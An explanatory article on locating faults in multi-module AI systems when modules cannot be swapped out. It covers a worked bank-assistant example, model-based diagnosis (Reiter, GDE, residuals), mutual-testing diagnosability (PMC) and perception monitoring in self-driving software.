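# Locating faults in deployed AI systems without replacing their parts

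## Finding a faulty part that cannot be swapped out

Fault localisation, also called fault isolation, means finding which part of a system has the defect that made it fail. A familiar workshop method is to replace the suspect part with a good one and see whether the trouble stops. Many AI systems are also made of several parts, including language models, which are programs that produce text from patterns in very large amounts of writing. Often there is no good replacement for a language model, so the people who run the system have to find the fault with every part still in place.

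A module is a part with its own inputs and outputs. A learned module's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers set during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another's input.

### One wrong fee, four possible origins

In an invented example, a bank runs an assistant that tells customers what a service costs. The assistant has four modules that run in sequence. A retriever, R, fetches the passages from the bank's policy documents that match the question. A language model, M, reads the question and the passages and sets up the fee calculation. A tool, T, an ordinary program with written rules, computes the fee. A second language model, C, compares the result with the question and the passages, and either passes it on to the customer or corrects it first.

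A customer with a student account asks what it costs to send €2,000 abroad. The current policy charges 1.5% on standard accounts and 1% on student accounts, so the fee is €20, but the assistant answers €30.

Any of the four modules could have caused the mistake. R may have fetched last year's policy, under which every account paid 1.5%. M would then have set up a reasonable calculation from the wrong page, and C would have found no mismatch because it compared the fee with that same page. Alternatively, R may have fetched the current page and M may have taken the rate from the wrong row. M may also have correctly requested 1% of €2,000, and T may have added a €10 handling charge that the bank abolished long ago but nobody deleted from the program. Or the first three modules may have produced the correct fee of €20, and C may have applied the standard rate and wrongly changed it to €30. If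 the mistake began in M or T, C may well be faulty too, since it had the current page and still let a wrong fee through.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. It defines an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. If T is the faulty part, the leftover rule is the fault, the €30 passed from T to C is the error, and the €30 on the customer's screen is the failure.

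Any of these can occur without the next. The handling-charge rule has no effect until someone asks about a transfer abroad. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. An error can also disappear before it leaves the system, as this one would have if C had corrected the fee.

The same definitions apply inside the system. When T delivers a wrong figure, T has failed as a component, and that failure is an external fault for C. To keep the terms apart, "failure" below means a wrong output of the whole system, and "fault" means the defect in a module, or in the machinery around the modules, that can produce it. Control engineers use "failure" more narrowly. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) list *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* uses it only for a permanent loss of a required function, and calls an intermittent irregularity, such as the bank's, a "malfunction".

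Errors pass from one module to another, so the module where a fault appears is a poor guide to where it started. Helicopter Maintenance Magazine's *Avionics Troubleshooting Part One* explains that one aircraft system can show a fault because it relies on bad input from another. It gives mechanics the axiom "Whichever system is understood the least will be blamed the most", and says the autopilot is usually the one blamed. In the bank's assistant, the module blamed most would presumably be M.

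Detecting a failure, locating its fault and explaining the fault are separate tasks. The bank detects the failure when somebody compares €30 with the policy. It locates the fault when it establishes that, say, R sent the wrong page. It explains the fault when it learns that the search index still contained last year's documents. IFAC makes similar distinctions. Isolation follows detection and determines the kind and location of a fault, identification determines its size and behaviour over time, and diagnosis covers both isolation and identification. For machine-learning systems, Shankar and Parameswaran (2021), in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, propose first detecting a drop in performance, then diagnosing which components have errors, and then reacting with a fix.

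Even detecting a fault can take a while. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) examined changes to public code on GitHub that moved applications off language models their providers had withdrawn. Two coders checked a sample by hand and found 180 genuine migrations, 14 of which involved a silent failure. In one application, a dog-breed identifier, the error-handling code replaced the message "this model no longer exists" with a fixed answer, so it returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog.

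### The swap test

A swap test replaces a suspect part with a good one to see whether the failure disappears. Helicopter Maintenance Magazine's *Avionics Troubleshooting, Part TWO Tips, Tips and More Tips* describes one that needs no spare part. In its example, the pilot's and copilot's instruments show different headings. Each side has its own heading reference unit, so the mechanic records how both headings compare with the standby compass, exchanges the two units, and compares again. The discrepancy stays on the same side if the units are good. If it moves to the other side with a unit, that unit is the likely cause.

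The mechanic can draw this conclusion without knowing how the units work, because both do the same job to the same specification and differ only in condition. Hardware testers use a reference system, or "golden unit", for a similar purpose. But Avižienis and colleagues limit the golden unit to physical faults such as wear and breakage. For development faults, which are mistakes people make when designing or building a system, the reference is generally the specification or a second implementation of it.

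A fault in a model's parameters is a development fault. Swapping in an exact copy of M, as a mechanic would, does not help, because the copy has the same tendency to take the rate from the wrong row. A copy running on other equipment can, however, expose a fault in the original equipment. To find a fault in the parameters, the spare has to be a different model that does the same job, and such a model is hard to find.

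### Why a learned module often has no spare

A programmer could write a second version of T from the same fee rules, but M has no such rules. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixes That Fail* that learned models rarely behave like interchangeable modules because they lack an explicit specification of what they do. Any substitute therefore differs from the original in many ways, including ways unrelated to the fault.

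Verint, a company that sells customer-service software, ran into this when the model behind its question-answering product approached retirement. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a successor. On the company's own test questions, the old model replied "I don't know" 11.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B, which became the main replacement, did so 3.19% of the time and also gave more correct answers. The replacement was a good business decision, but it would be hard to interpret as a swap test. Suppose the bank replaces M and the fee is then correct. M may have been faulty, or R may have fetched last year's page and the new model, unlike the old one, used the date at the top.

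Retraining M from scratch does not reproduce the same part either, because the result depends on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models with different seeds and measured how much their probabilities for the next piece of text differed. The probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. This last convergence was faster in larger models and did not happen in the smaller ones.

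*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025), by contrast, compared fifty training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and found the course of training highly consistent apart from some outlier runs. Its largest model had 410 million parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The two findings are compatible, but the differences between models matter more for fault-finding. A swap test on a single failure depends on one answer, and two models that are alike on average can still disagree about one student's transfer fee.

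The most natural spare would be the version that worked last month, but when a third party hosts the model, that version may be gone. Kim notes that operators cannot keep a retired hosted model the way they can keep an old software library, because every request fails from the shutdown date. Notice periods range from two weeks to a year. An estimated 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79% to 84%). The coders classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as production repairs, so the 82% is not the share of applications that broke, but it suggests that few operators had a tested substitute ready. Operators who have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own data, are worse off, because a new base model makes the tuned version unusable.

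Another difficulty is that the neighbouring modules have usually been adjusted to the old model's behaviour. Tursio, whose software turns plain-language questions into database queries, wrote its prompts (the standing instructions to a model) for GPT-4-32k. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that these prompts passed every test on that model, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Some of the new failures surfaced in the parser, the program that reads the model's output, although the parser was sound and the cause was that GPT-4.5-preview departed from the expected format. Verint dropped two candidate models that could not keep to the XML format its product requires.

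These are two companies' accounts of their own products, and neither suggests that replacing the model is impossible. Tursio rewrote its prompts and got back to 100% on GPT-4.1. Casey and colleagues found that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well to new models, and their attempts to improve it brought no clear gain. However, a swap test needs to change only one thing. If the engineer also rewrites the prompt to suit the new model, either change could be the reason a failure disappears.

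Replacing a part with a better one can even make the system worse. In a system that detects cars in pairs of camera images, Wu and colleagues replaced the model that estimates distance with one that had a lower test error (1.21 instead of 1.28), then retrained the car detector to suit it. The detector's average precision still fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The new model was more accurate close up but less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The drop is small, but anyone who treated the replacement as a swap test would have blamed the new model rather than the old one, despite the new model's lower test error.

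### What an engineer can still do

An engineer who cannot replace a system's modules has four ways to look for a fault. She can observe the system at work. She can send test inputs of her choosing to the whole system or to a single module. She can make an interface edit, which changes one message between modules during one run and leaves every module as it is. She can also replay a run by restarting the system from a recorded point, with or without an edit. She may not remove, replace or retrain a module during the search, though the repair afterwards may well involve all three.

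An interface edit leaves the part itself unchanged, though it can look like a replacement. Suppose the engineer suspects R. She takes the record of the failed run, replaces last year's policy page with the current one in the message from R to M, and reruns M, T and C from there. If the fee comes out at €20, the old page probably caused the failure. R will still fetch the old page for the next student who asks.

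Mathematically, R is a function that assigns passages R(*q*) to every question *q*. A replacement is a different function, which may return different passages for any question. The edit overrides only R(*q*₀), the passages for the question *q*₀ that the student asked, and only for that run. It therefore needs no spare retriever and avoids the side effects of installing one. But it provides less information than a replacement, because it doesn't show how a repaired R would do on other questions. The engineer also has to know, or guess, which passages R should have returned.

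A replay can differ from the original run even if nobody has edited anything, because language models often pick their words partly at random. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when engineers cannot systematically reproduce the conditions that trigger it. If M takes the wrong row one time in twenty, a single replay that ends in €20 is weak evidence that the engineer's change affected the result.

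### Three levels of access

How much these moves reveal depends on what the engineer can see. If she has only the inputs and outputs of the whole system, such as a question about €2,000 and an answer of €30, all four stories about the bank's assistant look the same to her. Shankar and Parameswaran complain that some commercial monitoring tools track only the data going into a model and the predictions coming out, and so cannot suggest where in the pipeline a problem lies. They propose logging the inputs and outputs of every component.

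Such a log gives the next level, the trace, a record of what each module received and produced during one run. In the bank's case, the trace is different for each of the four stories.

| Where the trouble began | R sends M | M sends T | T sends C | Customer reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Last year's page: 1.5% for all | 1.5% of €2,000 | €30 | €30 |
| M | Current page: 1.5% standard, 1% student | 1.5% of €2,000 | €30 | €30 |
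| T | Current page | 1% of €2,000 | €30 | €30 |
| C | Current page | 1% of €2,000 | €20 | €30 |

The traces for R and M differ only in the page that R sent. An engineer who does not know which policy is in force will see a reasonable page and a calculation that follows from it, and may conclude that R and M are both sound. The trace records only what the modules did, so the engineer has to know from another source what they should have done.

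Traces still show only what goes into each module and what comes out, which engineers call black-box access. White-box access also shows the model's parameters and the numbers it computes between input and output. The bank can record traces by changing its own software, but it normally cannot get white-box access if an outside company hosts M. It may then be able to establish that M took the rate from the wrong row, but not what in M led to that choice. For some faults, the inputs and outputs fit more than one explanation, however many traces the bank collects.

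## Deducing the suspects from what each module should have done

An engineer who has a trace and knows how each module should behave can deduce which modules could be at fault. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) formalized this kind of deduction. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE), a program that performs it and also suggests what to measure next.

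Neither method needs a catalogue of known faults or a record of past breakdowns, which is an advantage with a new AI system because nobody has much experience yet of how it breaks. Reiter contrasts this approach with programs such as the medical system MYCIN, which codify human experts' rules of thumb.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

Reiter's theory starts from a system description (SD), a list of components and a set of observations (OBS). The system description states how the components are connected and how each one normally behaves. A typical rule is "if this multiplier is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs". The rule does not specify what an abnormal multiplier does.

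If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is normal, at least one component must be abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components, Δ, for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {component *k* is normal, for every *k* outside Δ}

contains no contradiction. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside Δ would also work. Without this condition the theory would be useless, because the assumption that everything is broken explains any observation. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) calls that the trivial diagnosis.

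Both 1987 papers use a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. In de Kleer and Williams' version the inputs are *a* = 3, *b* = 2, *c* = 2, *d* = 3 and *e* = 3.

| Component | Normal behaviour | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | *x* = *a* × *c* | 6 | not measured |
| M2 | *y* = *b* × *d* | 6 | not measured |
| M3 | *z* = *c* × *e* | 6 | not measured |
| A1 | *f* = *x* + *y* | 12 | 10 |
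| A2 | *g* = *y* + *z* | 12 | 12 |

The prediction *f* = 12 depends on M1, M2 and A1. Since *f* is actually 10, those three cannot all be normal. Such a set is called a conflict, and the first one here is {A1, M1, M2}.

The second conflict is less obvious, because it involves an output that looks right. If we assume nothing about M2 but take the other four components to be normal, M1 gives *x* = 6. Since *f* is 10 and A1 adds correctly, *y* must be 4. M3 gives *z* = 6, so A2 should produce *g* = 4 + 6 = 10. But *g* is 12, so {A1, A2, M1, M3} is also a conflict.

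Every diagnosis must include at least one member of each conflict. A set that does so is called a hitting set, and Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. For this circuit they are {A1}, {M1}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, so either could be the only fault. M2 could not be the only fault, because an output of 4 from M2 would have lowered *g* to 10 as well. If M2 is faulty, a second fault in A2 or M3 must have brought *g* back up to 12.

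Five components allow 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and the two measurements rule out only five of them. The minimal diagnoses summarize the other 27, because adding broken parts to a diagnosis never creates a contradiction. In larger systems, even this shorter list can be too long. Siddiqi and Huang note that the number of diagnoses can grow exponentially with the number of components, though only one of them matches the actual faults. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson pointed out that Reiter's procedure for finding hitting sets could miss some diagnoses, and they published a corrected version.

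### Choosing the next measurement

GDE narrows the list by giving each candidate a probability. It starts from each component's failure rate and assumes that components fail independently. In de Kleer and Williams' example, every component has a 1% chance of being faulty. After *f* and *g* are measured, the probability that only A1 is faulty is 0.478, as is the probability that only M1 is faulty. Double faults account for most of the rest.

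The program measures its remaining uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of candidate *i*. Entropy is highest when all candidates are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. For each point it could measure, GDE lists the possible results, works out the entropy each would leave, and averages these figures according to how likely the results are. It recommends the point with the lowest average. It looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences would take too much computation.

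De Kleer and Williams convert the result to a score from 0, for a perfectly informative measurement, to 1, for a worthless one. Here *x* scores 0.28, *y* 0.94 and *z* 0.97. Measuring *x* separates the two main suspects, because *x* must be 4 if M1 is the only fault and 6 if A1 is. In either case *y* and *z* must both be 6, so measuring them would not separate the two.

Their example has a double fault, in which M2 outputs a value that is 2 too low and A2 adds 2 too much. When *x* turns out to be 6, the probability that A1 is at fault rises to 0.942. They suggest that an engineer might stop at a threshold such as 0.9, which would mean blaming A1 even though it is sound. Further measurements give *y* = 4 and then *z* = 6, and GDE ends with {A2, M2} at 0.970. They do advise a higher threshold where a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences.

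In a chain of modules, the best place to measure is often the middle. Suppose that 16 modules run one after another, each is equally likely to be faulty, and the last output is wrong. The engineer checks the message that leaves module 8. If it is wrong, the fault lies in modules 1 to 8; otherwise it lies in modules 9 to 16. Each further check halves the suspects again, so she needs four checks to find the faulty module. If one module is more likely to be faulty than the rest, the best point moves. In a chain of four inverters with a wrong final output, de Kleer and Williams find it best to measure after the second. When the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as the others, it is slightly better to measure directly after the first.

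Halving is reliable only if the error stays visible in every later message, somebody can judge whether an intermediate message is right, and there is only one fault. If modules 3 and 12 are both faulty, the search finds module 3 and stops.

The bank's assistant can break the second condition, because C reads the passages from R directly as well as the fee from T. Suppose R fetches last year's page, but the student mentions in her question that she pays 1%. M uses her figure and T computes €20. C then compares the fee with the old page and "corrects" it to €30. An engineer who starts in the middle sees that M sent the right calculation, so she searches T and C, even though the fault is in R.

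### Residuals and fault signatures

Control engineers reached a similar method from another direction. They combine the equations of a system until only measured quantities remain, and then subtract one side from the other. The result, a residual, is zero when the measurements fit the equations. Cordier, Dague and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, derive three residuals for the same circuit:

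- *r*₁ = *f* − (*ac* + *bd*)
- *r*₂ = *g* − (*bd* + *ce*)
- *r*₃ = *f* − *g* − *ac* + *ce*

With *f* = 10 and *g* = 12, *r*₁ and *r*₃ equal −2, and *r*₂ equals 0. A fault signature table records which components each residual depends on.

| | A1 | A2 | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *r*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *r*₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is the signature of a fault in its component. A1 and M1 have the same signature, and so do A2 and M3. The pattern of zero and non-zero residuals can't distinguish faults with the same signature, so the engineer needs a new measurement. If she measures *x*, she gains the residual *x* − *ac*, which depends on M1 but not on A1.

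The same thing happens in larger systems. In *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis*, Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa (2024) model two connected water tanks with ten components and four tests. A faulty controller has a signature that no other single component shares. But a fault in the second tank has the same signature as a fault in the sensor on its outlet valve. They also note that noise keeps real residuals from being exactly zero, so engineers use a statistical test to decide when one is large enough to count as nonzero.

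An engineer can read such a table by rows or by columns. If she reads by rows, she takes each non-zero residual as a conflict. Here *r*₁ and *r*₃ give the same two conflicts as before, and so the same four diagnoses. Control engineers usually read by columns, looking for a signature that matches the whole pattern 1, 0, 1. Only faults in A1, M1 or both fit. They rule out the double faults {M2, A2} and {M2, M3} because they take the zero in *r*₂ as proof that A2, M2 and M3 are sound.

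Cordier and colleagues call this the exoneration assumption: every faulty component disturbs every residual it is involved in, and two faults never cancel each other out. They show that the two readings agree when both make the same assumption, and the longer *Conflicts Versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* sets out the exact conditions. The assumption fails in de Kleer and Williams' example, where M2 and A2 were faulty but their errors cancelled in *g*, so the column reading clears both.

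### Partial checks for learned modules

To apply the method to the bank, the engineer has to describe what R, M, T and C should do, and her description of C alone can change the list of suspects. If she says only that C leaves a correct fee unchanged, the prediction of €20 depends on all four modules. The answer of €30 then gives the conflict {R, M, T, C}, and each module by itself is a diagnosis. If she adds that C corrects any fee that disagrees with the policy page, C should have produced €20 whatever M and T did, provided that R sent the right page. The conflict shrinks to {R, C}. M may still have introduced the error, but it can no longer be the only faulty module.

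Nobody can guarantee the second description, because C is a language model and will miss some errors. Using the first description, she reads the message from M to T. The student's account calls for 1% of €2,000, but the message contains 1.5%. This gives the conflict {R, M}, so the diagnoses are now {R} and {M}. She then reads the page that R sent. If it is last year's page, R is at fault. If it is the current one, M is at fault, because it should have taken 1% from that page. She finds the faulty module in two checks, as expected when halving a chain of four.

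She could do this because she knew the right answer to this question. A multiplier has a rule that gives the right answer for every input, but M has no such rule, as Wu and colleagues observed of learned models in general. She therefore has to use partial checks, which test only some of the requirements for a correct output.

The simplest check is a format rule, such as "M's message must contain a rate and an amount". An invariant is a condition that holds in every correct run. For example, the rate M uses must appear somewhere on the page R sent. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. A percentage fee should double if the student sends €4,000 instead of €2,000, and the fee should stay the same if she only rewords her question. The engineer can test these relations without knowing the correct fee.

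GDE allows for such gaps. De Kleer and Williams point out that if the program makes only some of the possible predictions, it finds fewer conflicts and eliminates fewer candidates, but never eliminates one by mistake. If a check fails, and the check itself is right, the conflict therefore contains every module that helped to produce the compared outputs. If the engineer sends the €2,000 and €4,000 questions through the whole assistant and the fee does not double, the conflict is {R, M, T, C}, which does little to narrow her search. If she gives both questions to M alone, with the same page, and M uses two different rates, the conflict is {M}.

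A passed check does not clear a module in the same way. Suppose M wrongly takes 1.5% from the standard row of the current page. It still passes all three checks: its message has the right format, 1.5% appears on the page, and the fee doubles from €30 to €60 when the amount doubles.

T is different because its rules are complete. Cordier and colleagues describe a more cautious form of exoneration, in which a component counts as having behaved correctly in a given situation if its inputs and outputs fit its full model. If M requested 1.5% of €2,000 and T returned €30, T behaved correctly in that run, though it may still be faulty for other inputs. SOPHIE, an earlier program that de Kleer and Williams discuss, cleared a component by ruling out all of its known fault modes. That requires a complete list of the ways the component can fail, and no such list exists for a language model.

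A passed check can still make a module less likely to be at fault. Suppose that either module R or module M is at fault, with equal probability, and that a check catches 40% of M's mistakes and never raises a false alarm. If the check passes, the probability that M is at fault falls from 50% to 37.5%. To calculate this, the engineer has to estimate what share of M's mistakes the check catches, which she can do only from cases where she already knows the answer.

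A passed check is even weaker evidence when a module fails at random. De Kleer and Williams assume that no component changes its behaviour over time, which excludes intermittent faults, such as M taking the wrong row one time in twenty. If M's mistakes are independent of each other and the engineer asks the same question in two wordings, the two rates will differ in only 9.5% of trials. She has to repeat the check many times before a run of passes is strong evidence that M is working.

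The assumption of independent failures is also doubtful for two language models. If M and C misread the same kind of table, the probability of a double fault is far higher than the product of their separate failure rates.

### Learned models as the source of the checks

Recent work combines this kind of diagnosis with machine learning, but often uses the learned model to predict how some other system should behave, rather than diagnosing the model itself. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) replaces the hand-written equations behind the residuals with regression models trained on data, and uses an ensemble of neural networks to estimate how uncertain the predictions are. This suits machinery, where sensor readings are numbers and a residual is the difference between the actual reading and the predicted one. A residual for M's message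 would need a measure of how much two fee calculations differ in meaning.

*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) combines a graph neural network with Reiter's logic. It turns each conflict into a constraint and passes the constraints to a solver, which returns the minimal hitting sets. The step from conflicts to diagnoses is therefore as exact as in Reiter's 1987 method. However, the framework excludes components that don't contribute to any abnormal behaviour, so it could miss a fault whose effects are cancelled by another fault.

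Text needs a different kind of check, so *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) has a language model judge whether a set of written claims is consistent. Its algorithm narrows each inconsistency down to a small group of claims, then removes a hitting set, which contains at least one claim from every group. In the bank's case the claims might be "student accounts pay 1%", "this is a student account" and "the fee on €2,000 is €30". Any two are compatible, but all three are not. The language model's judgements take up most of the computation, so the algorithm looks for further conflicts only where inconsistency remains.

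Other researchers write the checks for a particular kind of system. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) covers retrieval pipelines like the bank's. It checks whether the pipeline retrieved the information that a question requires, passed it on and used it, all without needing a reference answer. These checks follow the modules' roles, so a failed check points to a particular stage. The bank's stale page would still be a hard case, because last year's policy contains a transfer fee and looks like an answer to the question.

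*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents AgentScope, a framework for locating faults in AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. AgentScope condenses the record of a run into a graph, uses a neural model to check it against invariants, and selects the error that best explains the bad outcome. The paper reports substantially better fault localisation than earlier methods on a public benchmark, Who&When, and on one of its own. This is evidence that imperfect checks can be useful in practice, but GDE's guarantee does not apply to them.

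The guarantee depends on every conflict being genuine. Suppose that R sent the old page and M followed it correctly, but a language model J, acting as judge, wrongly reports that M misread the page. If the engineer accepts the conflict {M} and combines it with {R, M, T, C}, the only diagnosis left is {M}, and she no longer suspects R, the component that failed. She can avoid this by counting J as a component that may be faulty. The judge's report then gives the conflict {M, J}, and the diagnoses are {M}, {J, R}, {J, T} and {J, C}. R is still a suspect, but only in combination with a faulty judge, so she has to find out how often J is wrong.

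## Letting modules check one another

An engineer who uses one module to check another must allow for the checker being faulty too. Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1960s, when they wanted digital systems to find their own broken parts. In *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966) expected future computers to consist of indivisible single-chip units that could test one another. They worked out how many faulty units such a system could identify "without replacement". A journal version followed (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1967), and engineers now call the approach the PMC model, after the three authors' initials.

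### Syndromes and diagnosability

In the PMC model, every module is either good or faulty, and some modules test others. The outcome of a test is 0 if the tester classifies the other module as good and 1 if it classifies that module as faulty. A good tester is always right, but a faulty one may give either outcome, whatever the state of the module it tests. The complete set of outcomes is called the syndrome.

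An outcome of 1 means the tester and the tested module cannot both be good, which is the kind of conflict GDE uses. If the outcome is 0 and the tester is good, the tested module is also good.

The diagnosability of a system, κ, is the largest number of faults that the tests can always identify. In other words, as long as no more than κ modules are faulty, any syndrome that occurs points to exactly those modules. Hakimi and Amin (1974), in *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, gave the full conditions. The tests in a system of *n* modules can identify any κ faults if and only if

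- κ ≤ (*n* − 1)/2;
- every module has at least κ testers; and
- for each whole number *p* from 0 to κ − 1, every group of *n* − 2κ + *p* modules tests more than *p* modules outside the group.

The first condition requires good modules to outnumber faulty ones. Suppose half the modules are faulty, and they happen to pass each other and fail all the good ones. The good modules also pass each other and fail all the faulty ones, so nobody can tell from the results which half is faulty. The second condition is needed because if a module has fewer than κ testers, all of them may be faulty, and then no reliable test shows whether the module itself is faulty.

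The third condition is easier to understand by comparing two rival explanations of the same syndrome. Suppose κ modules are faulty under each explanation, and *p* of them are faulty under both. The remaining *n* − 2κ + *p* modules are good under either explanation, so the engineer can trust their tests. If these modules together test more than *p* modules outside their group, at least one of the tested modules is faulty under one explanation and good under the other, and the result of its test rules out one of the explanations.

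Preparata and colleagues proved that the first two conditions are necessary. Hakimi and Amin later showed that these conditions are also sufficient if no two modules test each other.

### A ring of tests in the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank sets up three tests. C recalculates T's result, T checks the calculation that M requested, and M judges whether R's passages answer the question. Assume for now that a good module always judges correctly. No module tests C, so κ = 0, and the bank cannot be sure of identifying even a single fault. If C fails T and the other two tests pass, T may be faulty, or T may be good and C faulty.

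The bank then adds a fourth test, in which C states the rule behind its answer and R searches the policy documents for that rule. C fails if no passage supports it. The tests now form a ring in which C tests T, T tests M, M tests R and R tests C. Each of the four modules has one tester and no two test each other, so κ = 1. In the table below, *x* marks an outcome that could be 0 or 1.

| Faulty module | C tests T | T tests M | M tests R | R tests C |
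|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 1 | *x* | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 1 | *x* | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | *x* |
| C | *x* | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two rows can produce the same syndrome. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0 and there is at most one fault. T failed M, so one of them is faulty. If T were faulty, C would be good and would have failed T. But C passed T, so M is faulty. The engineer ignores M's test result for R because M is faulty.

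The ring can fail to identify two faults. If T and M are both faulty, T may pass M, and the syndrome may be 1, 0, 0, 0, as if T were the only faulty module. The engineer would then repair T and leave M unrepaired. Adding more tests among the same four modules would not help, because the limit for four modules is (4 − 1)/2, or 1.5 faults. To identify any two faults, the bank would need a fifth module and ten tests, two for each module.

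Preparata and colleagues also studied the more modest goal of identifying at least one faulty unit at a time. A ring of five units achieves this for up to two faults with only five tests. The engineer then has to repair the faulty unit before she can test again and continue the search, which is less convenient when the unit is a language model.

### Cross-checks in self-driving cars

A self-driving car's perception system turns sensor data into a description of the road, including the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians. Several of its modules observe the same scene, so they can be checked against one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapted the PMC model to such systems in a monitor called PerSyS.

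They used four kinds of consistency test. An input admissibility test checks that incoming data fall within an allowed range, such as the possible readings of a motion sensor. An input or output consistency test compares results from different modules, such as the obstacles found by the camera and by the lidar (a laser scanner). An input/output consistency test compares a result with the data used to produce it. For example, when a module combines several estimates of the car's motion, one of them may not fit the combined result. A temporal consistency test compares results from different times, since a car cannot move far between two consecutive GPS readings.

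They treated each run of a module as a separate unit so that they could include tests across time. They proved that extra tests never reduce κ. For obstacle detection with a camera, lidar, radar and a module that combines their results, κ was 1 at a single moment and 2 over two consecutive moments. The gain is smaller for lasting faults, because a module that is faulty at both moments counts as two faults.

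PerSyS was tested on Apollo Auto, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. In one scene, based on a 2020 crash in Taiwan, an overturned truck blocked the lane. Apollo missed the truck in 70% of the runs that included it, which led to 14 collisions. PerSyS detected the failure about four seconds before impact on average. In rain, 8.47% of its critical alarms were false, because Apollo sometimes mistook wet patches of road for obstacles. The monitor added less than 5 milliseconds of computing time.

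Locating the fault was harder than detecting the failure. In a second experiment, the part of Apollo that estimates the car's position received false GPS readings. PerSyS detected the problem every time, but it correctly identified both the GPS and the position estimate as faulty in only 46.43% of cases when it used data from two consecutive moments, and in none when it used data from one. The theorem offered no guarantee because there were two faults and κ was 1.

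### Tests that may be wrong

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) allowed for unreliable tests. They ran a later version of Apollo through ten simulated scenes, including a hidden pedestrian, a cyclist and two turkeys on the road. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the same four kinds of module in pairs to detect missing or phantom obstacles, position errors of 2.5 metres or more, and misclassified obstacles.

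They compared three ways of turning the test results into a diagnosis. The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests. The probabilistic method, a factor graph, uses training data to estimate how often each test catches a fault and how often it raises a false alarm. It then looks for the most probable combination of faults. If *fᵢ* is 1 when fault *i* is present and 0 otherwise, the probability that a test passes is

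P(pass) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*)^*fᵢ* × (1 − *aᵢ*)^(1 − *fᵢ*),

where *dᵢ* is the probability of detecting fault *i*, *aᵢ* is the probability of a false alarm about it, and the product covers every fault the test looks for. Suppose a test of the camera against the radar has a detection probability of 90% and a false-alarm probability of 5% for each. If only the camera is wrong, the test still passes 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. The third method trains a graph neural network to predict the faults directly from the test results.

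There were also two simple baselines. One attributes the fault to everything a failed test covers, and the other to whichever module the designer ranked as less reliable. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts without tests across time.

| Method | All verdicts | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 |
| Best graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 |
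| Designer's reliability ranking | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 |
| Blame everything covered | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 |

The factor graph did best overall, but the designer's ranking did best at identifying faulty modules, which matters most for a repair. The test set had only 165 samples with four modules each, so the ranking's lead over the factor graph amounts to 17 verdicts out of 660. With tests across time, the factor graph did better on modules, at 83.74% against 82.67%. Despite its accuracy, the factor graph missed many faults. Without tests across time, it found only 67.12% of the failures present, although 85.22% of those it reported were real.

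The number of faults the system is guaranteed to identify depends heavily on what a passed test means. If every test fails exactly when something it covers is wrong, κ is 5 for this system, counting individual kinds of failure rather than modules. If a test may also pass when everything it covers is wrong, κ drops to 3. If a pass rules nothing out, κ is 0. The smallest-set method relies on this last assumption and still got 91.06% of verdicts right, so the tests can be useful even when κ is 0 and nothing is guaranteed.

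A test can pass because both modules missed the same object, as in another scene, where a deer crossed the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera missed it, so the test comparing their outputs failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, their outputs agreed, and the alarm stopped while the deer was still on the road.

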